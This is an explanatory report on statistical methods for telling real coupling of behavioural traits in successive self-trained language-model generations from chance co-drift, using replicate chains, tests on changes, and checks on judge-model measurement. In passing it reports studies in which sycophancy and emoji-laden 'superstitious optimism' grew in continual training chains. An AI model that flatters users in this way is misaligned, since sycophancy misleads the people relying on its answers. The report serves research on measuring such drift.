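# Telling real trait coupling from chance co-drift across model generations

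## What coupling means and what chance can imitate

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other language models wrote. When each model's outputs train the next, behaviour shifts over the generations. Later models may flatter more, hedge more, or write longer words. Several such tendencies usually shift at once, and when two move together, developers need to know whether they are linked or drifted the same way by chance. If they are linked, correcting one will disturb the other, and measuring one gives information about the other. Neither is true if they moved together by chance. Geneticists faced this question about the bodies and behaviour of animals long before language models existed, and part of the vocabulary comes from them.

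In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own text ten times. By the end, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" were 126 per cent more frequent, hedges such as "perhaps" and "possibly" were 44 per cent more frequent, and the average word had grown from 4.9 letters to 6.2. Exclamation marks had almost disappeared. The model's text had become more formal and more hedged. The question is whether the increase in formality caused the increase in hedging.

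### The loop

A *trait* is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as the share of its sentences that contain a hedge. A *generation* is one round of producing data with a model and training the next model on that data. A *chain* is the sequence of generations descending from one starting model, which counts as generation 0.

Each round repeats the same steps. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), the current model writes 50,000 continuations of short prompts. Depending on the condition, a filter keeps all of them, a random 70 per cent, or the 70 per cent that a larger model rates highest on how well they convey their content. The experimenters fine-tune a model (train it further) on the continuations the filter keeps, measure its traits, and use it to write the next 50,000.

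Procedures differ most in which model is trained at each generation. Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the starting model each time, to separate damage to the data from damage that builds up in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In such a *restarted* chain, only data pass from one generation to the next, so whatever the previous model picked up is lost unless its text carries it. Liu instead kept training the previous generation's model, producing a *continual* chain in which the weights pass on too.

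Data alone can carry a trait from one model generation to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They let only digits and punctuation through to the next generation, which was always a fresh copy of the starting model. After ten generations, the models still mentioned owls in 21 per cent of their answers to questions about choosing an animal, while the starting model never mentioned them.

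Still, the choice between restarting and continuing can determine whether a trait grows. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to prefer their predecessor's answers to those of the starting model. In continual chains, traits such as superstitious optimism grew over successive rounds, in some runs until they saturated. With restarts, traits mostly did not grow, and in the one setting where they did, growth stopped after the second round.

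### Why two traits may move together

*Co-drift* means two traits changing together within a chain, whatever the cause. At least five causes could produce it in the GPT-2 case.

Formality may affect hedging directly. For example, a model that has drifted into an essay style opens a sentence with "however", which calls for an opposing view, so it adds "some argue". Or both traits may depend on a shared mechanism inside the model, such as an internal representation of scholarly prose that training strengthens as a whole. Either would count as *coupling*, a causal link by which whatever changes one trait also tends to change the other, beyond a general effect of training. Genetics makes the same distinction within pleiotropy, the association of one DNA variant with several traits. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* defines pleiotropy as biological when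 the variant acts on each trait directly, and as mediated when it acts on one trait that in turn affects another.

A third factor may shift both traits even if they are not coupled. In Liu's experiment, that factor could be the sampling rule. GPT-2 generated its training text by nucleus sampling, which draws each next word at random from the most likely candidates. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the single most likely word, the model produces hedges at about a third of the nucleus rate and connectives at a twentieth. So both depend on the random draw, and when Liu narrowed the sampling, nearly every feature declined, including hedges and connectives. A sampling rule that favours both would raise both in every chain, even if formality had no effect on hedging.

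Filters can also shift two traits at once. In the chains of Guo and colleagues, after ten generations without a quality filter, the share of regular verb forms was 0.87, and a score for how closely the form of sentences tracks their meaning was 0.31. With the filter, the figures were 0.71 and 0.48. Because the filter changed both measures, their shifting together is not evidence that either affects the other.

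Continued training is a possible third factor, so Liu ran a control with the same number of training rounds on fresh human text. In the control, no feature changed faster than 0.046 per generation on a logarithmic scale. In the self-trained chain, connectives rose at about 0.08, well outside the control's range, while hedges rose at only about 0.037, judging by their end points, which is within it. The control therefore indicates that the rise in connectives is not a by-product of further training, but it is weaker evidence for the hedges than Liu's description of the control rates as "near zero" suggests.

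Measurement can also make two separate traits in a model look coupled. If a judge model scores both formality and caution, and treats cautious phrasing as a sign of formality, every added hedge raises both scores. Geneticists call an association spurious pleiotropy when misclassification or study design creates it. Roe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score both the trait and the coherence of each answer, and in the rare supervised runs where a trait grew, coherence fell. Because the same judge gave both scores, a single quirk of style might have produced that pattern. But a count made without a judge supports the scores, showing that the answers were mostly emojis in the run that became most superstitiously optimistic.

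That leaves chance. Each generation trains on a finite sample that never exactly matches the previous model's tendencies, so it inherits the sampling error. *Drift* is the change in a trait caused by this sampling error rather than by a consistent push.

### A model of drift

Drift in animal populations can produce trends over the years even when the expected change in every generation is zero, as *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters*, a study of a songbird, points out. Its simulation adds a random draw with mean zero to the population's average each generation.

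*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) derives the size of the noise for the simplest kind of recursive text, in which M freshly sampled words replace the whole corpus each generation. If a fraction μ of the words has some property, the expected fraction in the next generation is still μ, with variance μ(1 − μ)/M. The same formula applies to a trait that 20 per cent of 1,000 independent training examples carry, if the model copies frequencies faithfully. The standard deviation is then about 1.3 percentage points after one generation and about 4 after ten. The paper distinguishes this drift from selection, in which filtering or ranking favours some forms over others. Selection that works the same way in every chain adds a trend.

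For two traits, x and y, a simple model puts these pieces together:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ + eₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + bₜ + fₜ

The terms aₜ and bₜ are the *shared trends*: the average change of each trait over all *replicate chains*, which are chains run under the same procedure from the same starting model with independent random draws. The terms eₜ and fₜ are noise. They differ from chain to chain and average zero. Their covariance is the expected value of their product:

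C = E[eₜ fₜ]

C is positive when chains that gain more formality than the average chain in a given generation also tend to gain more hedging than average, and negative when they tend to gain less. Dividing C by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1.

If the noise in one generation is independent of the noise in the next and C stays constant, the covariance of the two traits across chains after t generations is t times C. Biologists use a version for many traits, B = G(t/Nₑ), which *Intense natural selection preceded the invasion of new adaptive zones*, a study of leaf-nosed bats, credits to Lande and Lofsvold. B contains the trait variances and covariances between the diverged lines, G contains the genetic variances and covariances in the founding population, and Nₑ is the effective population size. The lines diverge more over more generations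 or with smaller populations, but G determines the pattern of that divergence across traits.

In a text counterpart, 20 per cent of the training examples hedge, 30 per cent are formal, and 12 per cent have both properties. If the properties were unrelated, only 6 per cent would have both. With 1,000 examples and faithful copying, C is (0.12 − 0.06)/1,000, and r is about 0.33.

Real chains depart from this because a share cannot go below 0 or above 1, and because a restart can pull a trait back towards the starting model's level, so old deviations fade instead of adding up. In work by Vo and colleagues, owl mentions fell from 56 per cent after the first step to 21 per cent after the tenth.

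### Coupled traits drift too

Traits that drift by chance can still be coupled, so showing that noise moved two traits does not rule out a link between them. If formality and hedging are coupled, a batch that happens to be rich in formal text raises both, and one that is poor in it lowers both, in every generation of every chain. In the model, coupling makes C differ from zero.

Uncoupled traits also drift, and they will often match in any one chain. With normally distributed noise and C at zero, the two traits end up on the same side of their averages in half of all chains. The share is only about 61 per cent at the r of 0.33 from the example, and about 80 per cent even at 0.8. A single chain is therefore not much better than a coin toss as evidence of coupling, and a correlation computed over its successive generations can be high even for two unlinked random walks. Chance co-drift is a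 match in one chain that recurs in no more than about half of the others. Choosing the pair after seeing the results makes a coincidental match easier to find, because the seventeen features that Liu tracked form 136 pairs.

Reruns by Roe and colleagues show how easily a striking chain fails to repeat. They took runs in which a trait had risen sharply, kept the same seeded model and settings, and changed only the random seeds of the later generations. The rise in superstitious optimism recurred in none of ten reruns, and the rise in sycophancy recurred in five of ten. These results concern single traits, but a match between two traits can depend on such a rise.

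Chance alone looks unlikely to explain the GPT-2 result, because connectives and hedges also rose together in Pythia-1.4B, by 109 and 293 per cent. A shared trend explains this joint rise well, but the rise does not show that the traits are coupled, because a third factor acting the same way in every chain would produce the same pattern.

Biologists have met the same problem. *Shared genetic architecture links energy metabolism, behavior and starvation resistance* compares experimental populations under different dietary regimes and finds that most of the measured traits diverged as predicted. The paper does not infer a common genetic basis from this, because an environment can select for many unrelated traits at once. Its better evidence is that the traits also varied together across replicate populations under the *same* regime, which had diverged by drift. Drift should not produce that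 pattern if the traits are genetically independent.

### Dependence and response

Saying that formality and hedging are linked can mean two different things, which need different evidence. One claim is that the traits are statistically dependent across chains, so knowing how far a chain's formality lies from the average helps predict its hedging. The experimenter can test this with replicate chains by subtracting the shared trend and running a permutation test, which compares the remaining association with the association found when the hedging records are shuffled among the chains.

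The other claim is that changing formality changes hedging. Only an intervention can test this directly, by training one model to be more formal, giving a control the same amount of training without the pressure toward formality, and comparing their hedging. Breeders do this by selecting animals on one trait, and they call the resulting change in another trait the correlated response.

| What joins the two traits | Do deviations correlate across replicate chains? | Does hedging change if training raises formality alone? |
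|---|---|---|
| Formality affects hedging | Yes | Yes |
| Hedging affects formality | Yes | No |
| Shared mechanism | Yes | Yes, if the training acts through the mechanism |
| Third factor, the same in all chains | No | No |
| Third factor that varies between chains | Yes | No |
| Measurement | Yes | The score changes, the behaviour does not |
| Chance | Only by luck | No |

A third factor can realistically vary between chains even when the recipe is fixed. Vo and colleagues used a fixed recipe to make eight owl-preferring models from different random seeds. The filter removed between 3.5 and 39 per cent of the number sequences from six of the models, and about 98 per cent from the other two. Chains that descend from such models train on very different amounts of data, which could shift many traits at once.

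Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) give an example of the intervention in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five models to answer more warmly, and the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users voiced a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. They then trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so the warmth caused the extra errors, not fine-tuning itself. Training a model to be sycophantic might not make it warmer, because the effect of one trait on another can run in only one direction, unlike a covariance, which is symmetric.

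Dependence without response is the more familiar problem, but traits can also show response without dependence. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a coupling by the response to fine-tuning. In its experiments, models were trained on documents about invented characters with two behaviours each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, both behaviours stayed at or near zero. When the models were then trained on only one of a character's behaviours, the other appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the model. In one of the two models, training instead on similar behaviours that the documents did not mention produced the second behaviour in at most 10 per cent of answers. Replicate chains of the models without this second round of training would not have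 revealed the link, because two traits that both stay at zero cannot show a correlation.

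## Why one chain cannot show that two traits are coupled

Replicate chains multiply the cost of an experiment, so a researcher may have only one. A chain like Liu's, with ten rounds of training, gives eleven measurements of each trait, from generation 0 to generation 10. If the researcher correlates the eleven values for formality with the eleven for hedging, the standard p-value will be badly wrong, as statisticians have known since the 1920s. The p-value is supposed to be the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the traits were unlinked.

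### Yule's nonsense correlation

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95. For 46 independent pairs of unlinked values, the standard deviation of the correlation is 1/√46, or 0.147, so the observed value was more than six standard deviations from zero, and the odds against chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was a fluke and the calculation was wrong, although one could invent a common cause, such as the spread of scientific thinking. The formula assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, but both series fell more or less steadily for decades.

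A random walk breaks the same assumption because each value contains all the steps before it, so a short walk tends to slope up or down. Yule calculated this effect for walks of ten terms, about the length of the chains in recent experiments with language models. If such a walk begins one unit above its own average, it ends 0.58 units below it on average. In the 60 walks he sampled, the figure was about 0.5. Two sloping series correlate strongly, positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't. The slope is stronger when changes persist, so that a rise in one generation makes another rise likely. Of 60 samples of that kind, only six began and ended on the same side of their average. A continual chain in which a style reinforces itself could behave like this.

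The effect is easy to reproduce by hand with the first twenty digits of π. Each odd digit moves a trait up one point, and each even digit moves it down one. The first ten digits apply to "formality" and the next ten to "hedging".

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | – | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Formality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
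| Digit | – | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Hedging | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The squared deviations from the average sum to 16.18 for formality and 20.91 for hedging, and the products of the paired deviations sum to 12.73. The correlation is therefore

r = 12.73 / √(16.18 × 20.91) = 0.69,

and the usual test for eleven pairs gives a p-value of about 0.02. A researcher would report a significant link. Yet the two traits moved in the same direction in exactly five generations out of ten, and the correlation between their changes is −0.09.

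### Why a longer chain does not help

Lengthening two independent random walks does not tend to bring their correlation closer to zero, whereas Yule expected a much longer record of marriages and deaths to show no appreciable correlation. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017) showed in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the expected square of the correlation between two independent Wiener processes, the continuous counterpart of random walks, is 0.2405, which makes the standard deviation of the correlation about 0.49. When they simulated pairs of independent 10,000-step walks, the middle 95 per cent of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For 10,000 independent pairs of observations, the range would be about −0.02 to 0.02.

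Measured from its own average, a long random walk is a sum of independent waves. The first completes half a cycle over the whole length, the second one cycle, the third one and a half, and so on. The expected variance of the k-th wave is proportional to 1/k², so the slowest wave, the tilt, accounts for 6/π² of the total, or 61 per cent, and the next for 15 per cent. Doubling the chain's length stretches the slow waves and adds only fast ones with hardly any variance. Correlating two walks therefore means comparing little more than one or two numbers from each, whether the walks have fifty steps or five thousand.

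The p-value fails because the correlation needed for significance shrinks as the chain gets longer, while the spread of correlations between unlinked walks does not. For a chain of ten generations, the cut-off at the 5 per cent level is a correlation of 0.60, and two unlinked walks with normally distributed steps exceed it roughly a quarter of the time. In longer chains, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100 per cent.

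Ernst and colleagues prefer the term "volatile" correlation for what this report calls chance co-drift, and they keep "spurious" for two series that both depend on an unobserved third. A third factor, such as the sampling rule, needs a separate remedy, which one chain cannot provide.

### Ranks and distances

The problem might come from the correlation coefficient itself. The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient depends on the size of the values, and a walk wanders further from its start over time, so a measure that uses only the order of the values might do better. Two statisticians settled this question for the common alternatives in a pair of papers.

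Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied Spearman's rho, which correlates ranks, and Kendall's tau, which counts how often two series order a pair of time points the same way. The values of both stay widely scattered across unlinked pairs of walks, however long the walks are. At 2,000 steps, Pearson's coefficient exceeded 0.5 in absolute value in 40 per cent of unlinked pairs, Spearman's in 37 per cent and Kendall's in 14 per cent.

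| Coefficient | Limiting variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.241 | 0.49 |
| Spearman | 0.222 | 0.47 |
| Kendall | 0.108 | 0.33 |

Kendall's figure is smaller mostly because it uses a different scale. With normally distributed data, a Kendall coefficient of 0.33 corresponds to a Pearson coefficient of 0.49, so there is almost no improvement. The usual significance tests for Spearman and Kendall also perform badly. At the 5 per cent level, they gave false positives for about 94 per cent of unlinked pairs at 2,000 steps.

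Distance correlation can be high even between unrelated random walks. It compares how far apart two time points lie in one trait with how far apart they lie in the other, for every pair of time points, so it can detect nonlinear links. For independent draws from a population, its true value is zero only if the two quantities are independent. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reports an average of 0.50 between unlinked walks of 5,000 steps, with 82 per cent of pairs above 0.3. When the measure was applied to the individual steps of the same walks, the average was 0.025. The walks score high partly because distant generations tend to differ more than neighbouring ones in any random walk, so both traits share this pattern even if they are unrelated.

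Shuffling the generations does not fix the test. Zhu and Xie kept one walk fixed, shuffled the time points of the other 199 times, and compared the observed distance correlation with the shuffled ones. This wrongly found a link in 94 per cent of pairs at 100 steps and in all 300 pairs at 500 steps. A shuffled walk jumps about and no longer resembles a walk, so it is the wrong comparison. The permutation test across replicate chains avoids this problem because it keeps the generations of each record in order.

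One can instead set the cut-off by simulating unlinked walks. Xie and Zhu did this and got cut-offs of 0.81 for Spearman and 0.60 for Kendall, which brought the error rate back to between 4.7 and 5.6 per cent for three different step distributions. This test is valid for a single pair of traits if both are walks with no trend and independent steps, but it is weak. Xie and Zhu constructed two walks in which each step of the second is an exact function of the matching step of the first, but the steps have zero covariance. In the long run, the test detects this dependence no more often than it gives false positives.

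### Correlating changes

A more natural repair, which works for two pure random walks, is to correlate the changes from one generation to the next instead of the levels. In the example from the digits of π, this changed the correlation from 0.69 to −0.09. Ernst and colleagues note that the correlation between the steps of two independent walks tends to zero as the number of steps grows. When Zhu and Xie applied their shuffling test to the steps, it gave false alarms in about 5 per cent of cases, as it should.

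The first weakness of a single chain is measurement error. In the earlier case of 1,000 training examples per generation, the correlation between the true changes was 0.33. Suppose an experimenter measures each trait on a separate set of 500 answers. The error in one measurement then has twice the variance of one generation's drift, and each measured change contains the errors of two measurements. Drift therefore accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the measured changes, and the expected correlation falls from 0.33 to about 0.07. Even with perfect measurement, an experimenter would need about 70 changes to detect a correlation of 0.33 four times out of five, and a chain of ten generations provides only ten changes.

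If more formal training text increases hedging only in the next generation, changes in formality and hedging within the same generation may show no correlation. Zhu and Xie note more generally that a test on changes does not test the same thing as a test on levels unless a model of the process connects the two.

A shared trend can also make unlinked traits look coupled, even after differencing. Differencing turns a steady trend into a constant, which does not affect the correlation, but training rarely moves a trait at a constant rate. If two unlinked traits each move 8 points in the first generation, then 4, then 2, then 1 as they approach a plateau, their changes correlate perfectly.

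This last weakness rules out any argument from one chain alone. In the earlier model of drift, the change in formality is aₜ + eₜ. One chain gives only this sum for each generation, and no calculation can separate its two parts. For example, if the experimenters use a new batch of prompts each generation and the batch for generation 4 happens to be scholarly, formality and hedging may both jump. If every replicate chain received the same batch, the jump would appear in all of them, and subtracting the average across chains would remove it. In a single chain, the jump looks the same as a random fluctuation that moved both traits because they are coupled.

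### Removing a trend

Researchers who suspect a trend often fit a straight line to each series and correlate the residuals. This works if the trend is a straight line and the deviations from it are independent, but it fails with drift because a line fits a random walk rather well. On average, a fitted line explains 60 per cent of the variance of a long random walk that has no trend. In the example, it explained 65 per cent for formality and 56 per cent for hedging, even though both series were generated from the digits of π.

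Removing a straight line from a random walk leaves residuals that are still far from independent. The fit removes most of the tilt but leaves slow waves, the largest of which accounts for 38 per cent of the remaining variance. For two long unlinked walks, removing a line from each lowers the standard deviation of their correlation from 0.49 to about 0.37. About eight independent observations would give the same spread, but the usual test would treat the series as having hundreds or thousands.

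A more flexible curve removes more of the drift, but if the traits are coupled, it also removes the slow changes that show the coupling most clearly. A curve that is too stiff leaves part of the trend in the data. For example, Yuan and Shou (2025) observe that the sizes of any two exponentially growing populations will correlate. Subtracting a straight line fitted to each would leave two similar bends. The researcher therefore has to know the shape of the trend in advance, and could learn it only from replicate chains.

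### When one trait has settled

Some tests allow one trait to wander as long as the other is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical behaviour, including its average, its spread and how each generation resembles the next, stays the same over time. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) describes a family of these tests, and *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) describes a version called the truncated time-shift test. Both work with any measure of association, including distance correlation.

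The method slides the stationary series, here hedging, along in time. The experimenter takes a stretch of the wandering trait, say formality in generations 20 to 29, and computes its association with hedging over the same generations. The experimenter then repeats the calculation with hedging shifted by 1 to N generations in each direction. If hedging is stationary and independent of formality, each shifted pairing is as likely as the true one to give a strong association, so the true pairing should seldom have the highest value. Harris proves that its value is among the m highest with probability at most m/(N + 1).

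Under that bound, N must be at least 19 to reject independence at the 5 per cent level, even when m = 1. The record of hedging must therefore extend 19 generations before the stretch and 19 after it, which makes 48 generations for a stretch of ten. The chains of Liu, of Guo and colleagues and of Vo and colleagues had ten generations. Joining the end of the record to its beginning would avoid losing generations, but the bound would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

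A trait that follows a random walk is never stationary, because its spread across chains keeps growing. Restarted chains are better candidates, because of the pull back towards the starting model. Suppose that only a fraction α of a deviation survives into the next generation:

xₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + eₜ, with α between 0 and 1

Here x is measured from the level at which the trait settles. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the series is stationary and nonsense correlation gradually disappears. In *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1) processes*, Ernst and Huang (2025) show that the correlation between two unlinked series of this form shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the series. If the noise in the two series is correlated, the sample correlation approaches the true one, as Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025)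 show for continuous time in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths*.

How fast this happens depends on α. With n generations, the variance of the correlation between two unlinked traits is approximately

(1 + α²) / (n(1 − α²)).

At α = 0.5, a hundred generations give about as much information as 60 independent ones. At α = 0.9, they give only as much as ten or eleven, and the usual 5 per cent test would falsely indicate a link between unlinked traits about half the time. With a chain as short as ten generations, an experimenter cannot even distinguish α = 0.9 from α = 1, which is a random walk.

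The condition is realistic for a trait that has visibly levelled off in a long restarted chain, after the experimenter discards the early generations. The owl mentions that Vo and colleagues tracked would not qualify, because they were still falling. A trait that has levelled off at 0 or 100 per cent, as some did in the continual chains of Roe and colleagues, would not qualify either, because a trait that no longer varies cannot correlate with anything. Pairing a settled trait with a wandering one is also awkward, because if formality wanders without limit and hedging follows it, hedging should wander too. The test is therefore most informative when both traits have settled, but even then a third factor that changes from generation to generation could produce the association.

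Douissi and colleagues point out that methods for a single pair of paths suit fields where repeating an experiment is inconvenient or impossible, such as environmental science and finance. The same is true of families of released models, but a laboratory that trains its own chains can usually run more of them.

### Searching many pairs

This assumes that the researcher chose the two traits beforehand. An evaluation that tracks 20 traits has 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. If no pair is coupled and the test is valid, about 9 or 10 pairs will still pass at the 5 per cent level. If the results for different pairs were also independent, the chance that none passed would be less than 1 in 10,000. With Liu's 17 features, about 7 pairs would be expected to pass by chance.

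An ordinary correlation test produces many more false positives when traits drift. In a chain of ten generations, each unlinked pair has about a one in four chance of passing, so roughly 50 of the 190 pairs would pass. Based on Ernst and colleagues' figures for long random walks, nine or ten unlinked pairs should have very convincing correlations, above 0.83 or below -0.83. If training also pushes most traits steadily up or down, nearly every pair will pass, including pairs connected only by having gone through the same training.

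A stricter significance threshold can correct for the number of pairs, but only if the p-values are valid, and in a single short chain only very strong correlations will pass it. With ten changes per trait and 190 pairs, the 5 per cent level is divided by 190, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.9 to be significant.

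## Measuring two traits without making them correlate

Replicate chains cannot separate coupling from chance if the two scores share an error. An experimenter never sees how formal a model is, only a score based on some of its answers to some prompts, and that score often comes from another language model acting as a judge. For one chain, the two scores are

X = x + u

Y = y + v

where x and y are the model's true levels of formality and hedging, and u and v are measurement errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true levels, then across chains

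Cov(X, Y) = Cov(x, y) + Cov(u, v).

Measurement errors that rise and fall together add covariance that doesn't come from the models. Independent errors add no covariance, but they increase the variance of both scores, so a real correlation looks weaker than it is.

### Reliability and attenuation

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance across chains that reflects real differences between them. Suppose hedging scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across chains, and repeated scoring of one unchanged model gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Error then accounts for 1.9²/3², or 40 per cent, of the variance, and the reliability is 0.6. If the errors in the two traits are independent, and the reliabilities are R₁ and R₂,

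observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

If the two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂ of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.7 appears as 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the measurement errors correlate at c, the observed correlation gains a second term, c × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)). For two uncoupled traits with the same reliabilities and perfectly correlated errors, that term is 0.40. An experimenter who has only the two scores for each chain cannot tell this case from a true correlation of 0.7.

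Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂) corrects for attenuation and raises 0.42 back to 0.7. It also raises the spurious 0.40 to 0.67, so the correction is safe only when the two traits' measurement errors are independent.

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ, so a reliability figure from a public benchmark will not apply to replicate chains. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine judge models scored 42 systems on four sets of questions. Among the ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variance in individual scores on three of the four sets. Chains that descend from one starting model are probably even more alike, at least in the early generations.

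### The same answers

Scoring both traits on the same answers is the easiest way to create a shared error. In the earlier example, formality and hedging overlapped enough for their shares in a random batch of texts to correlate at 0.33. The shares will correlate just as strongly if an experimenter repeatedly draws 500 answers from one unchanged model with those tendencies and computes both shares from each draw. We should expect the same correlation across ten unchanged chains. Length alone can create a correlation, since a longer answer has more room for both a connective and a hedge.

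Scoring formality on one set of answers and hedging on another avoids this problem, which is why the earlier calculation for a single chain assumed separate sets of 500. Experimenters who already have their answers can check for the problem by splitting them randomly into two halves and scoring both traits on each half. If formality and hedging covary more within the same half than across halves, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the excess comes from measurement error.

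### The same prompts

Prompts should be the same for every chain but different for the two traits. If each chain received its own prompts, a chain that happened to get scholarly questions would score high on both formality and hedging. Subtracting the average across chains removes this effect only if all the chains share one set of prompts. Sharing prompts also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If their scores are treated as separate samples, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

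Even on a fixed set of prompts, a chain can react unusually to particular prompts. If one chain has become stiff and cautious only about medical questions, and both traits are scored on the same medical questions, both scores will overstate how far the chain has moved in general. Scoring each trait on its own set, with both sets drawn at random from one pool, makes it unlikely that the same few prompts will distort both scores. If the experimenter used one set for both traits, a correlation that collapses when a few prompts are left out is a sign of this problem.

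Small prompt sets make this worse. Roe and colleagues used 12 prompts per trait, so a 60-point jump on one prompt moves the average by 5 points. Their coherence scores came from the same answers, so they share these errors with the trait scores.

### One judge for both traits

People who rate others on several qualities tend to let their general impression influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for it in human raters back to Thorndike in 1920. Language models show something similar. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. After controlling for essay quality and judge strictness, Sunkavalli found that a judge's marks for different competencies still correlated at 0.26 on average, and at 0.49 for the worst judge.

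When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It is unclear whether models show more halo than people do. On two sets of English essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained human raters. But even as much halo as a human rater shows is enough to create a correlation in a study of co-drift.

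Scoring each trait in a separate call, on a different answer, keeps one reply from affecting both scores, but the judge may still react to a chain's overall style. If it marks down emojis, a chain that has started using them may lose points on every trait. Using a different judge for each trait helps if the two judges have different biases. To measure the judge's effect, an experimenter can have two judges score both traits and compare the correlations. If formality and hedging correlate at 0.5 when one judge scores both, but at 0.2 when each trait has its own judge, most of the apparent coupling comes from the judge.

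Even then, the remaining 0.2 may not be real, because different judges make some of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If k judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which gives about 3.5 for this panel. The average correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was 0.39, and the nine judges were worth 2.2. Both works measure errors in judging the same question, not errors in judging two different traits, so the figures cannot be inserted directly into the formula for attenuation. They do show that a second judge is no guarantee of independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from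 different companies. Where a trait allows it, a plain count of words or symbols is safer than a second model.

None of these precautions removes a real loss of coherence, which can change many traits at once.

### Scoring order

Hosted judge models also change over time. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, on a 1,000-point scale. If an experimenter scores each generation as soon as it is ready, and the provider replaces the judge after generation 5, both traits will jump at generation 6 in every chain, which looks like a shared trend. Running the chains one after another makes the problem worse, because the later chains will then differ from the earlier ones on both traits. Subtracting the average across chains does not remove that difference, and a permutation test will treat it as coupling.

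The remedy is to keep all the answers until the last chain has finished, remove any label that identifies the chain or generation, and score everything in random order. A change of judge halfway through then adds noise but does not favour any chain. Scoring the same few old answers at intervals shows whether the judge has changed. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays would have been enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. If the judge compares two answers side by side, their order also affects the result. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

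### Scoring a model that has not changed

All these checks need a baseline for how much scores vary when the model stays the same. The experimenter takes the starting model, generates new answers, scores both traits with the full procedure, and repeats this many times. Because the model has not changed, the variance of each score across repeats is its error variance, and the correlation between the two scores is the correlation between their errors. With 20 repeats, only a correlation above about 0.44 is significant at the 5 per cent level. As with changes in a single chain, detecting a correlation of 0.33 takes about 70 repeats, but repeats take much less compute than training.

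*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports mathematics scores for unchanged models under three random seeds. Even though each score averaged 32 attempts per problem, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30. Judges also add noise. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated the same response ten times, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most common one. Roe and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by averaging over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. They still required a rise of 15 points out of 100 before counting a trait as amplified, to stay above the remaining noise between runs.

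A baseline can come out too low for technical reasons. When Anand first repeated his judge calls, 99.8 per cent of the repeats were identical because the service was returning stored responses, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Setting a judge's temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) to zero can have a similar effect, since the judge can give the same wrong score every time.

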